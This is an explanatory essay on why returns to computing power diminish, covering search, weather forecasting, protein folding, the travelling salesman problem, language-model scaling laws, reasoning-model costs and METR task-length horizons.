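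### Search, forecasts and repeated attempts

The simplest cause is exhaustive search. Suppose a lock has n switches, each either on or off, and only one setting opens it. There are 2ⁿ settings, so a machine that can test C of them is sure to open any lock with up to

n = log₂ C

switches. At a billion settings a second, a machine needs most of a day for 46 switches. A machine twice as fast can open a lock with 47 switches in the same time, and one a million times as fast can manage 66. These are logarithmic returns. The cost of searching a game tree grows in the same way, except that each ply in Go multiplies the work by about 200 instead of two.

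Forecasts of chaotic systems, such as the weather, run into a similar limit. Small errors in the starting measurements keep growing until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every D days, the forecast stays useful for

T = D × log₂(E / e)

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error the user will accept. Suppose errors double every two days, the starting error is 0.1 degrees and the user will accept 3.2 degrees. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the starting error adds two days, and a 20-day forecast needs a starting error 32 times smaller.

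Greater precision takes much more computation. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the resolution of a weather model takes eight times the computation, because the model has to become finer in three dimensions. If the starting error shrank in proportion to the grid, extending a forecast from ten days to 20 would take 8⁵, or about 33,000, times the computing power. In practice a finer grid helps less than this, because it can't make up for missing measurements.

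A third cause affects programs that make many independent attempts and keep the best one. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the best of N attempts scores roughly

m + s × √(2 ln N)

If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten attempts scores about 65, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of 10,000 about 89. (The formula gives slightly higher numbers but grows at about the right rate.) Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, so the returns are worse than logarithmic. This result assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If outstanding attempts were more common than the curve implies, the gains would shrink more slowly, and if scores had a maximum, the gains would eventually stop.

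Repeated attempts work much better when an answer is either right or wrong and the program can recognise a right one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.1, ten attempts all fail 35 percent of the time, and 40 attempts only 1.5 percent. But real problems are rarely all equally hard. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.001, the program still fails on 49 percent of them after 40 attempts at each, because it has solved nearly all the easy ones and hardly any of the hard ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about tests of AI systems: the shape of the curve depends partly on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, which test designers seldom choose deliberately.

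### Rare skills and work that processors can't share

Learning can have diminishing returns because some skills are useful far more often than others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a neural network's knowledge consists of separate chunks, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first.

For example, suppose the kth most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k². A learner with only the most common skill fails on 39 percent of occasions. With ten skills it fails on 5.8 percent, and with 100 skills on 0.6 percent. The 100th skill comes up 1 percent as often as the 10th. If a learner must see each skill the same number of times to learn it, going from ten skills to 100 takes 100 times as much training and cuts failures to about a tenth. In general, the failure rate is roughly proportional to one over the square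 root of the amount of training, so halving it takes four times as much training.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern on artificial datasets. They also tentatively found that how often a language model uses each of its skills roughly follows a power law of the required kind. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago games played by AlphaZero-type programs, where the frequency of a position follows a power law in its frequency rank.

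The order of learning may have other causes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) considers a "domino" model, in which the network learns skills one after another and each takes about as long as the last. In the example above, going from ten skills to 100 would then take only ten times as much training, and halving the failures would take twice as much training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. So the returns to training depend on how skills build on each other as well as how common they are.

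Computer scientists noticed something similar well before today's language models. Grace quotes Ernest Davis on working out what a pronoun refers to. Choosing the most recent possible noun is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderate effort improves on this, but in Davis's experience, even very large amounts of data and effort beyond that brought steadily smaller gains.

Extra processors can also fail to help because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction p of a job divides perfectly among N processors and the rest doesn't divide at all, Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up as

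1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

If 95 percent of a job can be divided among processors, ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast, 100 make it 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 make it 19.6 times as fast. Adding more can never make it 20 times as fast. Even a very small indivisible part can waste a lot of hardware. Deep Blue's 480 chips did the work of about 80, the same loss as if 1 percent of the search had been indivisible.

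Amdahl's law applies to adding processors, not to making each processor faster, and it assumes a job of fixed size. But a weather service that gets more processors usually runs a more detailed model, and the part of the work that can't be divided among processors may then be a smaller share of the total.

### Records from five fields

Thompson and colleagues wanted to know how much computing power had improved performance in their five fields. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. They also checked whether larger jumps in computing power went with larger jumps in performance, because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. The last column of the table shows the gains estimated by this stricter test.

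| Field | Data points | Gain from 10 times the computing power | Variation explained | Gain in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 0.21°F |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 22 percentage points |

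The weather records come from NOAA, the US weather agency. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, reducing the error by one more degree would take about 1,000 times the computing power. NOAA's computing power grew by 51 percent a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

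The fitted lines also imply that NOAA needed about 700 times the computing power to make five-day forecasts as accurate as its three-day forecasts had been, or about 27 times for each extra day. This is consistent with the theory that each extra day multiplies the computing power needed by a constant factor. The factor is almost ten times the one in the idealised example, probably because computing power doesn't by itself improve the starting measurements. For forecasts of four days or more, though, the stricter test showed no clear effect of computing power.

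The oil figures are less trustworthy. Companies use computers to map the rock under the seabed from reflected sound waves, so they drill fewer dry wells. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped Total and ExxonMobil for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next. For BP, they estimated the success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing, as the easier sites ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates mean that computing raised the success rate by 228 percentage points over those 21 years and harder sites lowered it by 294. Both trends may be real, but they moved steadily over the same years, so the regression can't reliably separate two such large effects.

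The protein data are even sparser. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, but could work out the computing power for only five programs. These programs used very different methods, so the gain of 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing power includes the benefit of better methods.

A second analysis in the same paper shows how large that benefit may be. The Rosetta@home team, which uses volunteers' computers, kept its method the same and generated more candidate structures for each protein, which is close to just keeping the best of N attempts. For the hardest proteins, the regression table lists a gain of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every tenfold increase in computing, or 0.3 points out of 100. The paper's text gives 3 percent, ten times as much, which may be a mistake. Even the larger figure is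 less than half of 6.7 points.

Better methods and faster hardware tend to arrive together, as they did in chess and Go, and a regression attributes the effects of both to hardware. This affects the claim that computing power explains most of the improvement in four of the five fields. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the overlap when they attribute the gains to computing power and, implicitly, to the algorithms needed to use it.

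There is better evidence that computing power contributes something. NOAA tests whether a faster computer would be worth buying by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours on the existing one. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, and presumably wouldn't have if the machines made no difference.

The evidence that returns are logarithmic is weaker than the evidence that they diminish. For Go, a power law explains 63 percent of the variation, compared with 49 percent for a logarithmic curve. For chess, the logarithmic curve fits better, explaining 88 percent compared with 80 percent for the power law. For weather and proteins, the two fit nearly equally well.

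Results from five fields also can't show what happens in most tasks. All five fields use supercomputers or have competitions that reward every small improvement, and such fields attract attention because the next improvement takes a lot more computing power. Once computers could sort a company's payroll in seconds, nobody needed to measure the returns to sorting it faster. Thompson and colleagues still expect the pattern to be common, because much of science and engineering relies on finer approximations, deeper searches and repeated runs from different starting conditions.

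### Factoring and satisfiability

Grace's data on mathematical problems are useful because anyone can check the answers. Factoring a number means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. The obvious method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root. A 100-digit number has a 50-digit square root, so this takes up to about 10⁵⁰ divisions. Factoring a number two digits longer this way takes about ten times the computing power.

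The records grew much faster than that. The largest numbers factored went from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, an average of 5.5 digits a year. Over the last two decades of this period, the computation behind each record grew about 10,000-fold. With the obvious method, that would have added eight digits, but the records grew by around 110 because better methods had greatly reduced the computation needed for each extra digit. Grace couldn't determine how much of the gain came from hardware, and her conversion between older and newer units of computation is approximate.

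Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, just as with the lock. Grace looked at 189 problems that a solving competition used in two consecutive contests. After two years, the best programs took on average 35 percent less time. If they had searched exhaustively, this speed-up would have let them handle less than one extra variable.

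Progress was faster on harder problems. Those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 24 percent quicker each year, compared with 9 percent for those that had taken less than one second. Some of the difference may be due to newer processors in the 2011 contest, because more of the hard problems came from that contest.

Solving times for some individual problems fell much more abruptly. In a collection by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Others went from exceeding the time limit to taking a fraction of a second. Marques-Silva chose these examples to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the programs ran on. Even in his collection, one problem, c6288, was still unsolved at the end.

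### Does complexity theory make the pattern universal?

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits n cities and returns to the start. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ for 22 cities. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

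Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs an argument that such results severely limit what any AI can do. According to the argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult classes like this one, and agents can solve them only when they are small. More computing power or intelligence therefore lets an agent solve only slightly larger ones.

Naam's main example was chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but the field's problems are still hard. To model a molecule exactly, a program must solve the Schrödinger equation, which is impractical for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. According to Naam, the computation needed for the fastest and least accurate of these grows as N², where N is the size of the system.

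The table shows how much a trillion times the computing power buys at different rates of growth.

| Work grows as | Largest system with a trillion times the computing power |
|---|---|
| N | a trillion times as large |
| N² | a million times as large |
| N³ | 10,000 times as large |
| N⁷ | 52 times as large |
| 2ᴺ | 40 more particles |

All of these except the first count as diminishing returns, but their consequences are very different. An exact method whose work doubles with each extra particle would barely have advanced since the 1950s, while an N² method could handle systems a million times larger. Naam is right that N² is far worse than linear, but chemists who can accept the loss of accuracy have still gained a great deal from cheaper computing.

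Branwen's main reply is that the theory usually describes how long it takes to find an exact answer in the worst case, but people seldom face the worst case or need an exact answer. Quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, can take time proportional to n² on an unlucky list of n items, while merge sort never does. Programmers often prefer quicksort anyway because it is usually faster. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet one program Branwen cites solved a planning problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. The problem had enough structure that the program never had to undo a choice.

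The travelling salesman problem shows how much difference it makes to accept an approximation. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, which was 7,515,755,912 metres long in October 2025. A separate calculation shows that no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres, so the best known tour is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible one.

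The history of this record is a good example of diminishing returns. The best tour of June 2003 was already within 0.083 percent of the lower bound. By November 2008, researchers had shortened it by about 2,480 kilometres. Over the next 17 years they removed only another 192 kilometres, and the latest improvement was 44 metres. So Branwen's example shows that programs can get most of what a delivery company would want before further improvements require much more computing power, not that returns are linear.

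Finding a good answer can also take far less computation than proving that it is the best. In December 2024, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, within an hour he had a tour of the bars that was 0.09 percent longer than the optimum, and the next day he had one that turned out to be optimal. Proving that it was optimal took until March 2025 and used about 44 years of processor time.

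The number of possible tours was roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. To avoid checking them one by one, the program first solves an easier problem, in which half of the salesman can take one road and half another. The solution to this problem is never longer than the best real tour, and the program adds rules that exclude impossible tours to close the gap between the two lengths. If a gap remains, the program splits the problem in two, for example according to whether the tour uses a particular road, and repeats the process on each half.

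Larger problems have not always taken more computing time. In 2018, a proof for 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time, nearly six times as much as the later proof for 81,998 Korean bars. For the bars, the researchers spent longer on each subproblem, which left far fewer to examine. They warn that they may have been lucky with this example, since they couldn't run enough trials to find out.

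Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two programs can both take exponential time while one runs 1,000 times as fast as the other. How much this helps again depends on the problem. In the same amount of time, the faster program could open a lock with about ten more switches, while an equal speedup would let an N² method in chemistry handle a system about 32 times as large.

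The reply doesn't work for every problem. An approximate factor of a large number is worthless, and people who use factoring to protect secrets choose numbers that are hard to factor. Competition organisers draw random SAT problems from the range that existing programs can barely solve. Still, Branwen shows that knowing a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to predict the returns to computing power. One also has to know which cases come up in practice and how good an answer has to be.

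### Linear returns and thresholds

Some tasks have almost linear returns. Merge sort takes time proportional to n log n, so if a computer can sort a million items in a second, one twice as fast can sort about 1.9 million. If the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program can sort them by counting how often each one occurs, which takes time proportional to n.

Returns are also close to linear when a task consists of many separate jobs. Twice as many computers can analyse twice as many medical scans or serve twice as many customers. The value of the work may still grow more slowly if people do the most useful jobs first. The claim that returns diminish in most tasks is therefore easier to defend when output is measured by the quality of one answer to a hard problem than when it is measured by the number of answers.

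Other tasks have thresholds below which more computing power brings no benefit. Branwen quotes the example of a program that needs a week to compute tomorrow's weather. A computer twice as fast still produces the forecast two and a half days late, which is no use to the user. A computer ten times as fast produces it in time, so returns increase sharply around the threshold.

Oil exploration went through such a change. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to solve the full equations for sound waves travelling through rock in three dimensions, so companies pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling had become feasible by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite a success rate of 70 percent for wells drilled with the three-dimensional method, compared with 30 to 35 percent without it.

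Thresholds and smooth diminishing returns can exist in the same data. If a field contains thousands of problems, each with its own threshold, average performance will rise gradually even though each problem goes straight from unsolved to solved. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work that found this in language models, where averaging hides sudden improvements on groups of examples.

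### When a new algorithm changes the curve

A better algorithm can do the same kind of work faster or change how the work grows. Doing the same work faster has the same effect as buying more hardware. An exhaustive search that runs 1,000 times as fast can handle ten more bits, but each further bit still requires twice the computing power. If a better algorithm instead reduces the work from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2), as ideal alpha-beta pruning does for game trees, the same computer can handle twice as many bits, and each further doubling of computing power adds two bits.

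Faster hardware and better algorithms have both produced large gains outside games. Grace cites a report on computer models of magnetic materials, in which faster hardware improved performance 1,000-fold between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms contributed another factor of ten million. For one type of linear programming, a method for planning under constraints, she gives gains of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from hardware. She warns that people tend to report the fields where progress has been unusually fast, so these numbers are probably not typical.

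Protein structure prediction is the most famous case. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a moderately sized one might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had resisted decades of growth in computing power. Protein folding was a reasonable example in early 2014, when replies to his essay included Hertling's *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014).

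In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It is a neural network that learned from known structures and from the similarities between related proteins, rather than searching through the configurations or simulating the physics of folding. At the measured rate, Rosetta@home's unchanged method would have needed 100 tenfold increases in computing power to gain even 30 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins, or ten such increases if the higher figure in the text is correct.

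AlphaFold 2 still used a lot of computing power, and it did not make the general folding problem easy. Natural proteins are a special case because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, and AlphaFold 2 may do poorly on a chain unlike any in its training data. The program also depended on structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, which faster computers alone could not have supplied.

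## Do today's AI systems show diminishing returns?

Most of today's best-known AI systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. How quickly their returns to computing power diminish depends on the measure. Their prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows. Raising their test scores by roughly equal steps requires multiplying the computing power used for each answer. The length of the tasks they can finish has grown much faster, but developers publish so little about the computing power behind that growth that it is hard to say how much each doubling of it contributed.

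### Prediction error

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on. A loss of L means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among e^L equally likely tokens, where e is about 2.72.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss followed a power law in training compute, C:

loss = k × C^(−0.050)

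where k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, turns the formula round in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion as the model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the new law as

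loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict human text perfectly. The table shows the results for compute budgets that increase a hundredfold at each step.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Avoidable part | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.85 | 12.8 |
| 10²² | 2.12 | 0.42 | 8.3 |
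| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.20 | 6.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.10 | 6.0 |

A tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the avoidable loss, and a hundredfold increase removes about half. The first hundredfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.43 and the last by only 0.10.

Ord considers the newer law even worse news than Kaplan's older one, because the curve flattens out. He is right about total loss, which falls by about 3 percent between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations under the newer law, compared with 11 percent under Kaplan's. But the curve flattens because total loss includes a fixed 1.7 that more computing can't reduce. The avoidable part falls with an exponent three times as large as Kaplan's.

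The exponent also varies with the set-up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from experiments with small models. These experiments used different training text from Hoffmann's team and a different way of dividing it into tokens. At 0.093, ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute instead of about 90. Trying both values would show how much an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude depends on the exponent.

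All these laws have described diminishing returns since 2020. But when people argue about whether AI has hit diminishing returns, they often mean that it is doing worse than the known power laws predict, according to *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on Gwern.net.

A small fall in loss can make a noticeable difference to users. Ord estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Hoffmann's law implies that a 70-fold increase in compute removes just under half of the avoidable loss. People could easily see the improvement each time, so it makes sense to look at what the models can do as well as how well they predict text.

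### Test scores and inference compute

Extrapolating test scores from training compute alone is risky. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80 percent of a set of tests and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. The best score on those tests was already above 90 percent, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

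One way to get better answers from a model is to let it work for longer. A reasoning model does this by writing out a chain of thought before it answers, which uses more inference compute, the computation a finished model performs on each task. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. On the chart, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as inference compute increased.

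But the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, warns that such charts make logarithmic returns look like steady progress.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that 100 times the inference compute raises a model's score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Ord found this on several tests that depend on reasoning, though some models level off earlier or improve more slowly. The odds of a right answer rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If the odds grow as a power of compute, the exponent is about 0.6. Thompson and colleagues' records imply nearly the same exponent for the odds of winning at chess and Go, which is probably a coincidence.

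Ord also looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful chains of thought more likely. OpenAI's charts suggest that the same improvement takes 10,000 times as much of this training, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. The table extends both curves from a starting score of 20 percent.

| Increase in compute | Score with more inference | Score with more reinforcement learning |
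|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 50% | 33% |
| 100 times | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 94% | 67% |
| 10,000 times | 98.5% | 80% |

For scores between 20 and 80 percent, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 percentage points, so the curve looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. It has to flatten as scores approach 100 percent.

The evidence for the second exponent is limited. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, so Ord had to infer its scale. A later OpenAI chart gives it some support, since accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Other companies keep such curves secret.

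Brute force produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis, though such a line doesn't prove that a model is using brute force. Ord compares o1 with the ordinary models in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models' scores also rose in nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 percent. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, but the published curves aren't enough to confirm it.

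A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence. Alpha-beta pruning, for instance, can double the slope for a game program. Ord points to a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The chart compares people and language models on machine-learning research problems, and shows that people gained much more from extra time than the models of 2024 did.

### What reinforcement learning costs

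Reinforcement learning improves a model directly and teaches it to make good use of a longer chain of thought. Ord (2025) separated these effects by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from. On three tests, the longer chain of thought accounted for 82, 63 and 92 percent of the improvement. Users pay for the longer chain of thought every time they use the model, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

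Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because developers had done so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. That increase of about 9% in the total improved results about as much as tripling the length of every answer would have. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025.

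Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which takes about 100 times the pre-training compute, would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. He calls this an educated guess. It assumes that 100 times the training compute is equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute, and he cites Jones's work on Hex, where the measured figure was closer to 225 times. With that figure, his method gives about 50,000 instead of a million. Either increase is far too large to be practical for a developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

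### How fast answers get cheaper

The ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles that people find easy, and its organiser, ARC Prize, publishes what each answer costs. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which the company had tuned for the test, scored 88 percent in its most expensive setting, while o1 scored 25 to 32 percent. In that setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 did in its cheapest setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person.

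Ord calculated that the price would take five years to fall a thousandfold, to a reasonable level. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and compute was getting about 1.4 times cheaper, so costs should fall about fourfold a year. In April 2025, Ord (2025) noted that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper setting of o3 from $20 to $200 per puzzle. He presumed that the expensive setting now cost $30,000.

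Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost was nearly 6,000 times lower than the original estimate for o3, and the score was higher. Developers may have trained later models on similar puzzles, so costs probably fell less for unfamiliar tasks. Still, forecasting from one model's curve can mislead, because each model had steep diminishing returns but later models got much better results for the same money.

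In a broader study, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found slower price declines. They combined test results with the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a practice version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). Their main analysis left out any model that an earlier model beat on both price and score.

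| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% range | Increase in odds with 10 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7 times |
| AIME practice test | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 32 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 5.4 times |

The last column is calculated from the study's regression coefficients, assuming that its logarithms are natural. On GPQA-Diamond, a model that cost ten times as much at the same date had 3.7 times the odds of a right answer, enough to raise accuracy from 50 to 79 percent. This is close to Ord's rule for inference, although the study compares different models and so mixes the effects of size, training and longer answers. The larger figure for AIME suggests that returns differ a lot between tests. The data for SWE-bench Verified are too sparse to show whether prices fell at all.

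Prices fell fastest for the best scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Yet the cost of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Both can happen at once. If prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

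Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. Holding the price constant cut the rate of progress by about half on GPQA-Diamond and by much less on the other two tests. Among the seven models that set GPQA-Diamond records, controlling for price made no difference. But seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from other progress, since prices and scores rose over the same period.

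### Step reliability and the length of tasks

The most direct reply to pessimism about scaling comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The model completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the longest task that it completes with probability s has

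n = ln s / ln p

steps. For even odds, s is 0.5. A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step can then finish 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable can finish 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement is less than one percentage point.

Each doubling of the length of task a model can complete requires a smaller improvement in its reliability on each step than the one before. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length, and so does going from 99.5 to 99.75 percent. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to stall while the tasks a model can complete keep getting longer.

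Measuring progress by task length changes the scale but doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute. When errors are rare, the task length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3, ten times the compute only doubles the task length, and raising it from 69 to 693 takes more than 2,000 times the compute. If errors fell only as fast as Hoffmann's avoidable loss, ten times the compute would add only 43 percent to the length. Returns become linear only if ten times the compute makes errors ten times rarer.

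To test how reliability depends on model size, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable values), fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Within each of two families of models, larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law, because each family had at most four sizes.

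The models also became less reliable as the task went on. To find out why, the team inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model saw in its previous answers, the more it made. Increasing the model's size didn't fix this, but in one family, more inference compute and training to use it did. That family's reasoning models were unaffected even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

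The team then asked models to add up as many numbers as possible in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent success, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. The two models would score almost the same on a test of a few hundred separate steps.

Real tasks are more complicated, because a model can notice and correct a mistake, steps vary in difficulty, and there may be several good plans. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

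### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, using more realistic tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

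METR has qualified these figures. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a correction to its method that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

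We can compare the growth in horizons with the growth in compute, though only roughly. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further threefold increase. Together they increase "effective" compute 12-fold a year. The table shows the exponent that would link horizon length to effective compute if that rate held throughout. The middle row uses the doubling time for METR's stricter 80 percent horizon, which *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives as 4.2 months.

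| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in a year | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.48 |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 0.80 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.15 |

Returns diminish about as quickly as a square root on the slowest estimate and are slightly better than linear on the fastest. The calculation attributes all the growth to training compute and algorithms, but developers were also rapidly increasing reinforcement learning and inference, so the true returns are probably lower. In October 2025 Ord predicted that scaling compute would bring less progress than people expected. Horizons have kept growing since then, but we can't infer the returns to compute from this because developers haven't disclosed how much they used.

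A 50 percent horizon can also make a model sound more dependable than it is. In his "half-life" analysis, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord proposes that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. In an example from *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks completes about 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. If this pattern holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of about five hours, and a 99 percent chance only for tasks of about 14 minutes.

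Longer tasks may also cost more to run. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that people extrapolate METR's trend without knowing what the work costs. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both triple, the model costs the same per hour of human work it replaces. If the cost of the task instead grows tenfold, that hourly cost more than triples.

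The extra cost might be worth paying. A contributor to *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task twice as long is only twice as valuable, as a constant hourly wage would imply. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. If these arguments are right, financial returns could grow faster than compute even while returns measured by test scores diminish.

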